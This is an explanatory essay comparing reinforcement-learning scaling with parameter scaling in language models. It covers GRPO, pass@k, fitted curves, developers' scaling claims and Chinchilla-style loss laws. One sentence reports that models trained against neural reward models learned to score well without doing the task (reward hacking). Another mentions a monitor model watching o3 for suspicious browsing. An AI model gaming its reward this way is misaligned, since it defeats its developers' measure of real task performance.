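# Reinforcement Learning Scaling and Parameter Scaling Compared

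## The two routes and the terms needed to compare them

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers have two main ways to train a more capable model. Parameter scaling means pretraining a bigger network, normally on more text. Reinforcement learning (RL) scaling means spending more computing power (compute) on training a pretrained network by trial and reward. Researchers have fitted smooth curves of performance against compute for both, and developers can use these curves to forecast the results of a large run from smaller ones. How far to trust a curve depends on what it measures, which depends on how each kind of training works.

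### Pretraining

Pretraining begins with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, hold random values. A program cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The pretraining loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A network that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08. After each batch of text, the training program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

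Training compute depends mainly on N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that running one token forward through the network takes about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. The total is about 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole run, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs roughly 4.8 × 10²² operations. This estimate leaves out a part of the work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, and the paper excludes from N the parameters that turn tokens into vectors. 6ND remains the usual estimate for a single pass through the data, and *On the origin of neural scaling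 laws* (2026) relies on it.

Parameters and data have to grow together. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when they raised one and held the other fixed. When pretraining compute rises tenfold, parameters therefore normally rise less than tenfold, and the rest of the increase goes into training on more tokens.

### One step of RL with verifiable rewards

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, but a plausible continuation can be a wrong answer. RL instead trains the model on a score for its answer. In an older version, the score came from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly documented methods for training models after pretraining, replaced the reward model with a verification function and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The check can be very simple. In *DeepSeek-R1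 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the model put its final answer to a maths problem in a specified format so that a program could compare it with the known answer, and they ran the model's code against test cases. They did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in large training runs, the model tended to find ways to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

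Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step on one prompt goes as follows.

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at the same problem. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. The checker scores them. Suppose 4 are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0.
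3. The training program computes the group's average reward, 0.25, and subtracts it from each reward. A correct rollout ends up with an "advantage" of +0.75 and a wrong one with −0.25. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.
4. The program changes the parameters so as to raise the probability of the tokens in the 4 correct rollouts and lower the probability of the tokens in the 12 wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how far a single batch of rollouts can push any token's probability.

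The cycle then repeats, with the updated model generating rollouts for other prompts. Guo and colleagues ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts per step. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta and several universities, mostly used 48 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each.

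The group average replaces a separate network. Proximal Policy Optimization, the earlier standard algorithm, trained a model of comparable size just to predict how much reward to expect. The average also makes each rollout's advantage depend on how hard the prompt currently is for the model. If 12 of the 16 rollouts had been correct, a right answer would have earned only +0.25 before the division and a wrong one −0.75. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update despite the compute spent on its rollouts. Khatri and colleagues call such prompts "zero-variance".

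This is why RL depends so heavily on pretraining. If the pretrained model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 rollouts will contain no correct answer about 85% of the time, and the algorithm learns nothing about that problem from those groups.

The training signal is also much sparser than in pretraining, where every token comes with a right answer. Outcome-based RL gives one score for a whole rollout, and Guo and colleagues allowed rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens for most of their run. In RL the model also produces its own training data, so the data change as the model learns, while a pretraining corpus stays fixed. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to doubt that pretraining laws carry over to RL. Another is that people design rewards ad hoc, while the pretraining loss has a clear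 meaning in information theory. The paper's experiments used game-playing agents, not language models, but both points apply to the procedure above.

6ND does not account for all the compute in an RL run, because the run generates rollouts as well as learning from them. In the typical set-up of Khatri and colleagues, 64 of 80 processors (GPUs) generated rollouts and the other 16 updated the model. They report compute in GPU-hours, so the horizontal axes of RL and pretraining curves often use different units.

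### More parameters, more RL, more inference

People use "scaling" to mean increasing parameters, RL compute, or inference compute. Increasing parameters means using a larger network, which the developer has to pretrain from the start. Increasing RL compute means running more rollouts and updates for a network of the same size. Inference compute is what a finished model uses when it runs, and a user can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or by asking it the same question many times.

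DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues trained by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, shows the effects of two of the three, RL training and inference compute. During RL, the model's average single-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its parameter count stayed the same. Sampling several answers to each problem and taking the most common one raised the score to 86.7% without further training. Inference compute can also increase within a single answer. *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites a method that appends "Wait" to make the model continue reasoning.

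In practice, RL training can also increase the compute a model uses at inference. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout RL, so the trained model used more inference compute per question than the model it started from. At step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of a rollout, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. A plot of accuracy against RL steps for this run includes the effect of longer answers, so I could not use its slope to measure the gain from training alone without a second plot at fixed answer length.

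Parameter scaling changes the size of the model, and RL can be applied to a model of any size, so a developer can do both. Khatri and colleagues state their RL formula for a "fixed model and training data," so a larger model needs a new curve. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and a larger mixture-of-experts model (a network that sends each token through only some of its parts). The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This single pair of models cannot isolate the effect of size because their architectures differ, but the result suggests that the return on RL depends on the pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies this dependence directly by varying the compute spent on each stage.

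### Pass rates

Reports on RL usually give pass rates instead of the loss given in reports on pretraining. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, in practice averaged over several attempts to reduce noise. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k with large k to find out which problems a model can solve at all.

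For one problem with success probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the group above, 4 of 16 rollouts were correct, so the estimated pass@1 is 25%, and the formula gives a pass@4 of 68%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. The better estimate uses the probability that 4 rollouts drawn from these 16 without replacement would all be wrong, which is 27%, so pass@4 is 73%.

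Two models with the same pass@1 can score very differently when allowed more attempts. Suppose one model always solves a quarter of the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while another has a 25% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but with 16 attempts per problem, the first still solves 25% of the problems and the second solves about 99%.

### The shapes of the curves

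Three kinds of curve recur, and each makes a different claim about what the next tenfold increase in compute will do.

- Under a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor. Remaining error means the distance from a floor that no amount of compute removes, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets it out. This is the usual form for pretraining loss.
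- Under a log-linear law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the score. Zheng and colleagues fitted one to the Elo ratings (a scale of relative strength, familiar from chess) of their game-playing agents.
- A sigmoid law is an S-shaped relation between the score and the logarithm of compute. The score climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a limit. Khatri and colleagues use this form for pass rates under RL.

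An invented example shows how much the choice of law matters. Each column gives a pass rate in per cent, and all three laws agree at the first two levels of compute. In this example, the power law's error rate approaches zero, while the sigmoid's pass rate levels off at 65%.

| Compute | Power law | Log-linear law | Sigmoid law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 10× | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
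| 100× | 54 | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000× | 66 | 82.5 | 64.5 |
| 10,000× | 75 | 105 | 64.9 |

The log-linear and sigmoid laws still give the same pass rate at 100 times the original compute, but they differ by 18 points at 1,000 times. At 10,000 times, the log-linear law gives a pass rate above 100%, which is impossible, so it can only hold over a limited range when the score is bounded.

The ceiling, written A, is the score that a fitted RL curve approaches as compute grows without limit. In the last column it is 65%. This value is an estimate, and it is specific to a particular model, dataset and training method. Saturation is the stage at which more compute on the same setup adds almost nothing to the score, as in the last two rows of that column. It tends to follow a fast start. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter essay on the work of Khatri and colleagues, observes informally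 that a model often makes about 80% of its accuracy gain in the first few steps.

Compounding requires more than continued improvement. The gains from one round of training must also raise the gain per unit of compute in the next. If a first round of RL adds 10 points and a second round with the same compute adds another 10, the gains have not compounded. They would compound if the second round added 15 because the first had made the model a better learner.

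### The question

Does a tenfold rise in RL compute buy a gain as predictable, as large and as repeatable as a tenfold rise in pretraining compute?

Pretraining has the longer record of predictable scaling. Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. In RL, Khatri and colleagues predicted the later part of long runs from the earlier part, chiefly on maths problems. Yet Zheng and colleagues, writing at Google DeepMind in October 2026, still describe RL as lacking a guiding principle for predictive scaling. Both can be right, because a method can extrapolate well on one kind of task even if no law is known for RL in general.

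The size of the gains is harder to compare, because a fall in loss and a rise in pass@1 have no common unit. Scaling both routes by the same factor also takes different amounts of compute. Khatri and colleagues report that the RL run behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. An RL run ten times larger would therefore have used 37.5% of the original pretraining compute, whereas scaling up pretraining tenfold would have used ten times the original amount.

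Gains that follow a power law are repeatable because each tenfold step removes the same fraction of the remaining error, for as long as the law holds. A model close to its RL ceiling gains almost nothing from the next step unless the developer changes the data, the training method or the model. Whether each such change yields more or less than the one before is an empirical question.

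## What developers have shown when they say RL scales predictably

Developers began using the language of parameter scaling for RL in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two scatter plots of accuracy against compute, one for RL training and one for inference. In both, accuracy rises steadily along a logarithmic compute axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. Plots of pretraining loss often use the same kind of axis, and the resemblance suggested that RL might have its own scaling law.

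OpenAI worded its claim more carefully than that. It wrote that o1 "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute, but also that the constraints on scaling RL differ substantially from those of pretraining and that it was still investigating them. When it announced o1's successor, o3, in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) made the comparison explicit, describing its RL work as "retracing the scaling path" of its GPT models and reporting the same "more compute = better performance" trend. That phrase doesn't specify how much performance improves with each tenfold increase in compute, which a developer needs to know when planning a large run.

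### OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3

The o1 training chart shows pass@1 on AIME, the school mathematics competition, on its vertical axis. OpenAI used the exam as a benchmark, so the chart is at least meant to show skill on problems the model had not trained on. The horizontal axis has no units, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the gain per tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI did not publish the values behind the dots or explain whether they come from one run or several, and it did not claim to have predicted any of them.

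Scores also depend on the inference setting. The finished o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. None of this improvement came from more training. A training chart is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer used the same inference setting for every point on it.

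In the livestream that introduced o3, OpenAI showed a second chart, which plotted AIME scores for both o1 and o3. *How far can reasoning models scale*, an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes from it that OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters did not explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI thinks it shows RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart has one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25%. If the axis included pretraining, a model with so little compute would probably score very poorly on AIME.

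These figures allow a rough check on the log-linear description. If the finished o1 scored 74%, its score rose by about 49 points over a thousandfold increase in compute, or roughly 16 points per tenfold increase. On a straight line, o3 would score about 90% with ten times o1's compute, and another tenfold increase would take the score past 100%. Because scores can't exceed 100%, AIME could not show whether the trend continued beyond o3, even if the line fitted perfectly up to that point.

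OpenAI wrote that between o1 and o3 it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude, so the performance gain combines the effects of both. The philosopher Toby Ord has used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much RL compute improves performance. Epoch AI's reply to him, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, calls the RL scaling data "thin" and says that RL has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3.

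### xAI's account of Grok 4

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further and claimed to have run RL on the scale of pretraining. According to *Grok 4* (2025), xAI trained the model on its 200,000-GPU cluster and "saw smooth performance gains" while using over ten times more compute than before. Its chart plots pass@1 on the text-only subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, against an axis labelled "Compute" with no unit.

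The chart separately labels results without tools, with tools, and with "TTC" (test-time compute, another name for inference compute). Part of the rise therefore comes from giving the model a code interpreter, internet access or more computation per question. Internet access is also a problem because a model can sometimes find an answer online. When OpenAI tested o3 with browsing on the same benchmark, it blocked some websites and had another model look for suspicious behaviour.

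xAI changed its training in other ways at the same time. It reported a sixfold improvement in the compute efficiency of its training, and it expanded its checkable training problems from mainly maths and code to many more subjects. The progress from Grok 3 to Grok 4 is then a comparison between two set-ups, so it does not trace a single RL curve of the kind that Khatri and colleagues fit.

The size of the increase is also unclear, because "ten times" has been used for different comparisons. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that xAI used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. At the launch event, according to R&D World, Musk described a tenfold increase in training from Grok 3 to Grok 4, and xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model. A tenfold increase in RL would increase total training tenfold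 only if RL already made up almost all of it, so either Musk meant RL alone or pretraining grew as well.

### Statements from 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the strongest claim that RL and pretraining scale alike. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that pretraining had well-known public trends across many orders of magnitude, while RL had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei answered that Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". He pointed to other companies' releases, in which maths contest scores rose log-linearly with training time, and added that Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of RL tasks.

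Amodei gave no chart, slope or list of tasks. His statement is some evidence because he can see Anthropic's internal results, but nobody outside the company can check it. His public evidence consists of other companies' charts, which have the gaps already described.

Amodei did explain why he expects the two to behave alike. In a document he wrote in 2017, he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients: raw compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, numerical stability, and an objective that can keep scaling. Predicting the next token and earning reward are both such objectives. He also compared today's RL with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text and generalised poorly, and models generalised more broadly once OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide sample of the web. He described RL as starting with maths contests,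 moving on to code and now spreading to many other tasks.

This is a reason to expect RL to keep producing gains as developers broaden it. A forecast also requires knowing how fast RL improves with compute and where it levels off, because training methods that all improve with compute can still differ in both.

Microsoft has published more detail. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report from June on a reasoning model of that name, describes RL that sustains "log-linear" improvement over many thousands of steps. Its charts show pass@1 on three benchmarks:

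- AIME 2025;
- a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems;
- SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix faults in real software.

The benchmarks are well known, which makes the scores easier to interpret than scores on private tasks. For the first two curves, Microsoft averaged each score over three neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Microsoft disclosed this averaging, which is a sensible way to reduce noise but also makes a curve look smoother. If the errors at each checkpoint were independent, averaging three would cut the scatter by about 40%. The final model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, so a log-linear trend on that exam can continue for at most three more points.

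Some developers no longer produce their final model with a single RL run, which makes its performance harder to forecast from an RL curve. Microsoft AI trained three specialists (one for science and maths, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety) and then combined them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek still uses RL to train specialists in separate domains, but has replaced the mixed RL stage that used to follow with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists give to each token. A curve for one specialist can predict that specialist's score, but predicting the released model's score also requires knowing how much of the specialists' performance it retains.

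### How large the RL runs have been

DeepSeek has disclosed the most useful figures. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint version of the paper by Guo and colleagues, reports that training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model, took another 80 hours or so on the same machines, and preparing example answers for it took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models after pretraining, compares this total with 2.8 million GPU-hours for the base model.

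| Model and developer | RL compute | Share of pretraining compute | Source of the share or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 101,000 H800 GPU-hours | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero and data preparation | about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours | about 5% | *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia | 140,000 H100 GPU-hours | under 1% | Epoch AI |
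| Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft | under 10²⁰ operations | under 0.01% | Epoch AI |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, Allen Institute for AI | about 134,000 GPU-hours (200 GPUs for four weeks) | not given | *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Grok 4, xAI | not given | "at pretraining scale" | xAI |

The small RL shares for the Nvidia and Microsoft models leave out some of the RL that made them good reasoners, so the shares don't show that RL needs little compute. Before RL, Nvidia's model learned from worked examples written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's learned from examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek and OpenAI had already used RL to train those two reasoning models.

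Estimates for the same model can also differ widely. Epoch AI's essay puts DeepSeek-R1's RL at about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 20% of pretraining, while DeepSeek's GPU-hours imply 5%. The higher figure looks wrong. An H100, the chip from which Nvidia derived the H800, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, 147,000 GPU-hours would yield about 5 × 10²³ operations if every chip ran at full speed throughout. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double this, but real runs fall far short of the maximum. In a separate analysis of AI companies' spending, Epoch AI assumes that RL uses only 5% to 20% of a chip's capacity, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining, mainly because RL involves generating rollouts.

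RL's share is therefore usually lower when measured in operations than in GPU-hours. GPU-hours are closer to what a developer pays, while operations are closer to the 6ND estimate for pretraining. Readers need to know which unit a share uses.

RL's share of training compute has probably risen since DeepSeek-R1, although good numbers are scarce. For the model before V4, DeepSeek's post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining cost, but that budget covers more than RL. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, disclosed using more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. The report is second-hand, but if accurate, it is the clearest case so far of RL overtaking pretraining.

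Broader claims have weaker support. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) quotes the OpenAI co-founder as saying that companies now spend more compute on RL than on pretraining, "based on what people say on Twitter". *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, involves RL. That figure covers only one supplier's work and doesn't directly measure compute.

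A developer can multiply RL compute quickly for a while if it starts as a small share of training compute. Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 essay that tenfold increases every few months would bring RL compute level with the largest training runs within about a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. The steep early part of the developers' charts therefore comes from a period when each tenfold increase was unusually affordable.

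### Questions to ask of a chart

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) contains one of the more informative RL charts from a large developer. Meta wrote that its new training system delivers "smooth, predictable gains". Readers can use six questions to judge how much of that claim the chart supports.

1. **Which tasks produced the score?** One plot shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data, and both rise log-linearly. A model can improve on problems it practises without getting better at others. Meta therefore added a second plot of accuracy on tasks that the model did not see in training, which also rises smoothly. Meta used the word "log-linear" only for the training data.

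2. **How different are the unseen tasks?** Meta did not describe them in the post. New problems of a familiar type are an easier test than a new type of work. Chetan Rane, who heads Scale AI's products for RL environments, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but that it has "fundamental limitations".

3. **What is on the horizontal axis?** Meta measured RL compute in training steps. A step costs more when rollouts are longer, and Muse Spark's reasoning changed length during training. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again. Equal numbers of steps therefore need not be equal amounts of compute. A line that is straight against the logarithm of steps could bend if Meta redrew it against GPU-hours.

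4. **Did inference compute stay the same?** The changes in answer length affect the vertical axis as well, as they did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so only a plot at a fixed answer length would isolate the gain from training.

5. **Which runs are missing?** Meta itself wrote that large-scale RL is notoriously prone to instability. Khatri and colleagues kept their first comparisons to about 4,000 GPU-hours because some training methods became unstable beyond that point. A developer announcing a product naturally shows the run that worked. A smooth curve from that run gives no estimate of how often the next one will fail.

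6. **What did the developer predict, and when?** For pretraining, Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models. It used the law to calculate that its new method needs less than a tenth of the compute of its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, to reach the same capability. For RL, the post has no equation, no slope and no predicted score to compare with the result.

To show that RL scaling is predictable, a developer has to forecast a score before the run reaches it. This means choosing a formula, fitting it using only the early part of the run, recording the score it predicts at a much larger amount of compute, and then continuing training to see whether the forecast was right. Fitting a curve after the run has finished doesn't test a forecast, since one can always find a line or curve that passes near a rising set of points. If pass@1 rises from 40% at step 100 to 50% at step 1,000,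 a log-linear law predicts 60% at step 10,000. A final score of 53% would count against that law even if the whole curve looked smooth.

Khatri and colleagues tested whether RL scales predictably by fitting a curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and comparing the extrapolated curve with the second half. The slides for their 2026 conference talk cited the pages on o1, Grok 4 and Muse Spark as motivation and asked whether RL can achieve "smooth scaling like pre-training". The developers' charts are good evidence that more RL improved these models over the range shown, and a good reason to ask that question. Meta's post does not report a test that would answer it for Muse Spark.

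## What the parameter-scaling curve predicts

The standard for judging RL comes from two studies of pretraining loss, published in 2020 and 2022. Both teams trained many small models, fitted formulas to their losses, and used the formulas to plan models that a developer can usually afford to train only once. They agreed that loss falls smoothly with scale but disagreed about how to divide a larger budget between parameters and data.

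### The two original studies

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law in parameters, tokens and compute, as long as the other factors did not limit performance. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Ten times as much compute therefore divides the loss by 10^0.05, a reduction of about 11%, and doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%.

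When the team held the parameter count fixed and varied the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed only slightly. A developer could therefore use the law to forecast the loss without first settling every detail of the design.

To make the best use of a given amount of compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended raising parameters in proportion to compute to the power 0.73, and tokens in proportion to compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

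Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They took the training curves of all their runs and found which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss.
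- They fitted a single formula for loss to all the final results.

The three estimates of the exponent relating optimal parameter count to compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute rises tenfold.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended there. The other cause was model size. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the curve relating compute to the lowest achievable loss bends slightly, so projections from very small models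 differ from projections from larger ones.

The team then tested its advice by predicting that the best model for the amount of compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. It trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. The team made its forecast before the run, and the developers' RL charts include no such forecast. However, the team forecast only the best model size, not the score, and it had only these two large runs to compare.

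### The formula and its constants

The third method used this formula for the final loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The parameter term, a/N^α, is the extra loss from the network's limited size. The data term, b/D^β, is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. Kaplan and colleagues did not include a term like E in their basic power laws, although they wrote that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

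Hoffmann and colleagues published constants that were wrong enough to matter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 runs from a figure in the original paper by reading each point's position and colour, then refitted the same formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
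| a | 406.4 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| b | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |

They found two errors. The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped too early, because the original team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The original team confirmed this. The published formula implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with the first two methods.

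*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found a smaller discrepancy in the parameter counts. The reported counts for several of the smallest models are 5% to 7% higher than the standard formula gives. With α near 0.35, an error of 7% in N changes the parameter term by only about 2.4%.

### A worked example

With α = 0.34, increasing the number of parameters tenfold divides the parameter term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. The refitted exponent gives nearly the same factor. The table applies the refitted constants to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Each row has ten times the parameters and training tokens of the row above, so it uses 100 times the compute.

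| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 |

The first tenfold rise in parameters takes 0.197 off the parameter term, the second 0.088 and the third 0.040. The total loss falls by 0.399, then 0.176, then 0.077, although each step takes a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Each tenfold rise in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor, E, so pretraining gains are predictable even though they shrink. The loss curve has a limit, as the sigmoid curves for RL do, so having a ceiling does not in itself distinguish RL scaling from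 parameter scaling.

Raising the parameter count alone reaches a limit much sooner. With 20 billion tokens of text, even an infinitely large model would have a predicted loss of 2.173, because the data term would stay at 0.356. The model in the second row, with 10 billion parameters and ten times as much text, has a lower predicted loss.

The bottom two rows are extrapolations, since the largest model behind the fit had about 16 billion parameters. Comparing the two sets of constants gives an idea of the risk. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the original unrounded constants predict a loss of 2.531, nearly identical to the refit's prediction. For the 1-trillion-parameter model, they predict 1.795, which is 0.083 lower than the refit's. That difference is larger than the total improvement the refit predicts from the last hundredfold increase in compute. Choosing between curves that fit the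 same small models equally well can therefore change whether a very large run seems worth paying for.

Later tests of the formula show the same pattern. *Skaling* (2026) fits it to a collection of training runs and compares its errors inside and outside the fitted range. The R² is 0.995 (1 would be perfect), but the error on the most distant runs is about three times the error inside the range. The paper also proposes a new formula in which the effects of parameters and data depend on each other. On the same runs, the new formula roughly halves the error inside the range but barely reduces it on the most distant runs.

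### From loss to benchmark scores

A good forecast of pretraining loss doesn't necessarily show whether the next model will write working code or solve harder problems, which is what a developer wants to know.

One reason is that a task can require many correct tokens in a row. Suppose a model must get all 100 tokens of a solution right and has the same chance of success on each. At 97% per token, it solves the task about 5% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. The loss on those tokens falls from 0.030 to 0.010 to 0.001, a change that would hardly show in the average loss. The average also covers every kind of text, so it can fall because the model has become better at something the benchmark does not test.

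*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) measured how often the forecast works, using 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores fell as models got better at predicting text, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

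The text used to measure loss also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages, models pretrained on the RedPajama corpus appeared to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering test, than models pretrained on the C4 corpus. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. On another test, CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean trend in a second with slightly different settings.

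The 39% figure is probably not a fair estimate for frontier models. The data come from two existing projects, and some of the missing trends may reflect only a narrow range of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project but a visible one in the other. The second project's models covered a wider range of losses.

There is also evidence that the link is tighter when the pretraining data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which, under that condition, pretraining loss corresponded to capability across changes in scale, architecture and even the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The condition is easy to meet in a research project but much harder to meet between two generations of a commercial model, because developers keep changing their data.

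Other researchers have tried to forecast scores in different ways. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models accuracy directly from the training budget instead of from the loss, using 48 budgets and five ratios of tokens to parameters. One version of its formula allows for a ceiling below 100%. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens, which the average hides. Across 66 tasks, it predicted accuracy 44% better on average than S-shaped formulas did, but it gives up the simple equation that made the original laws easy to check.

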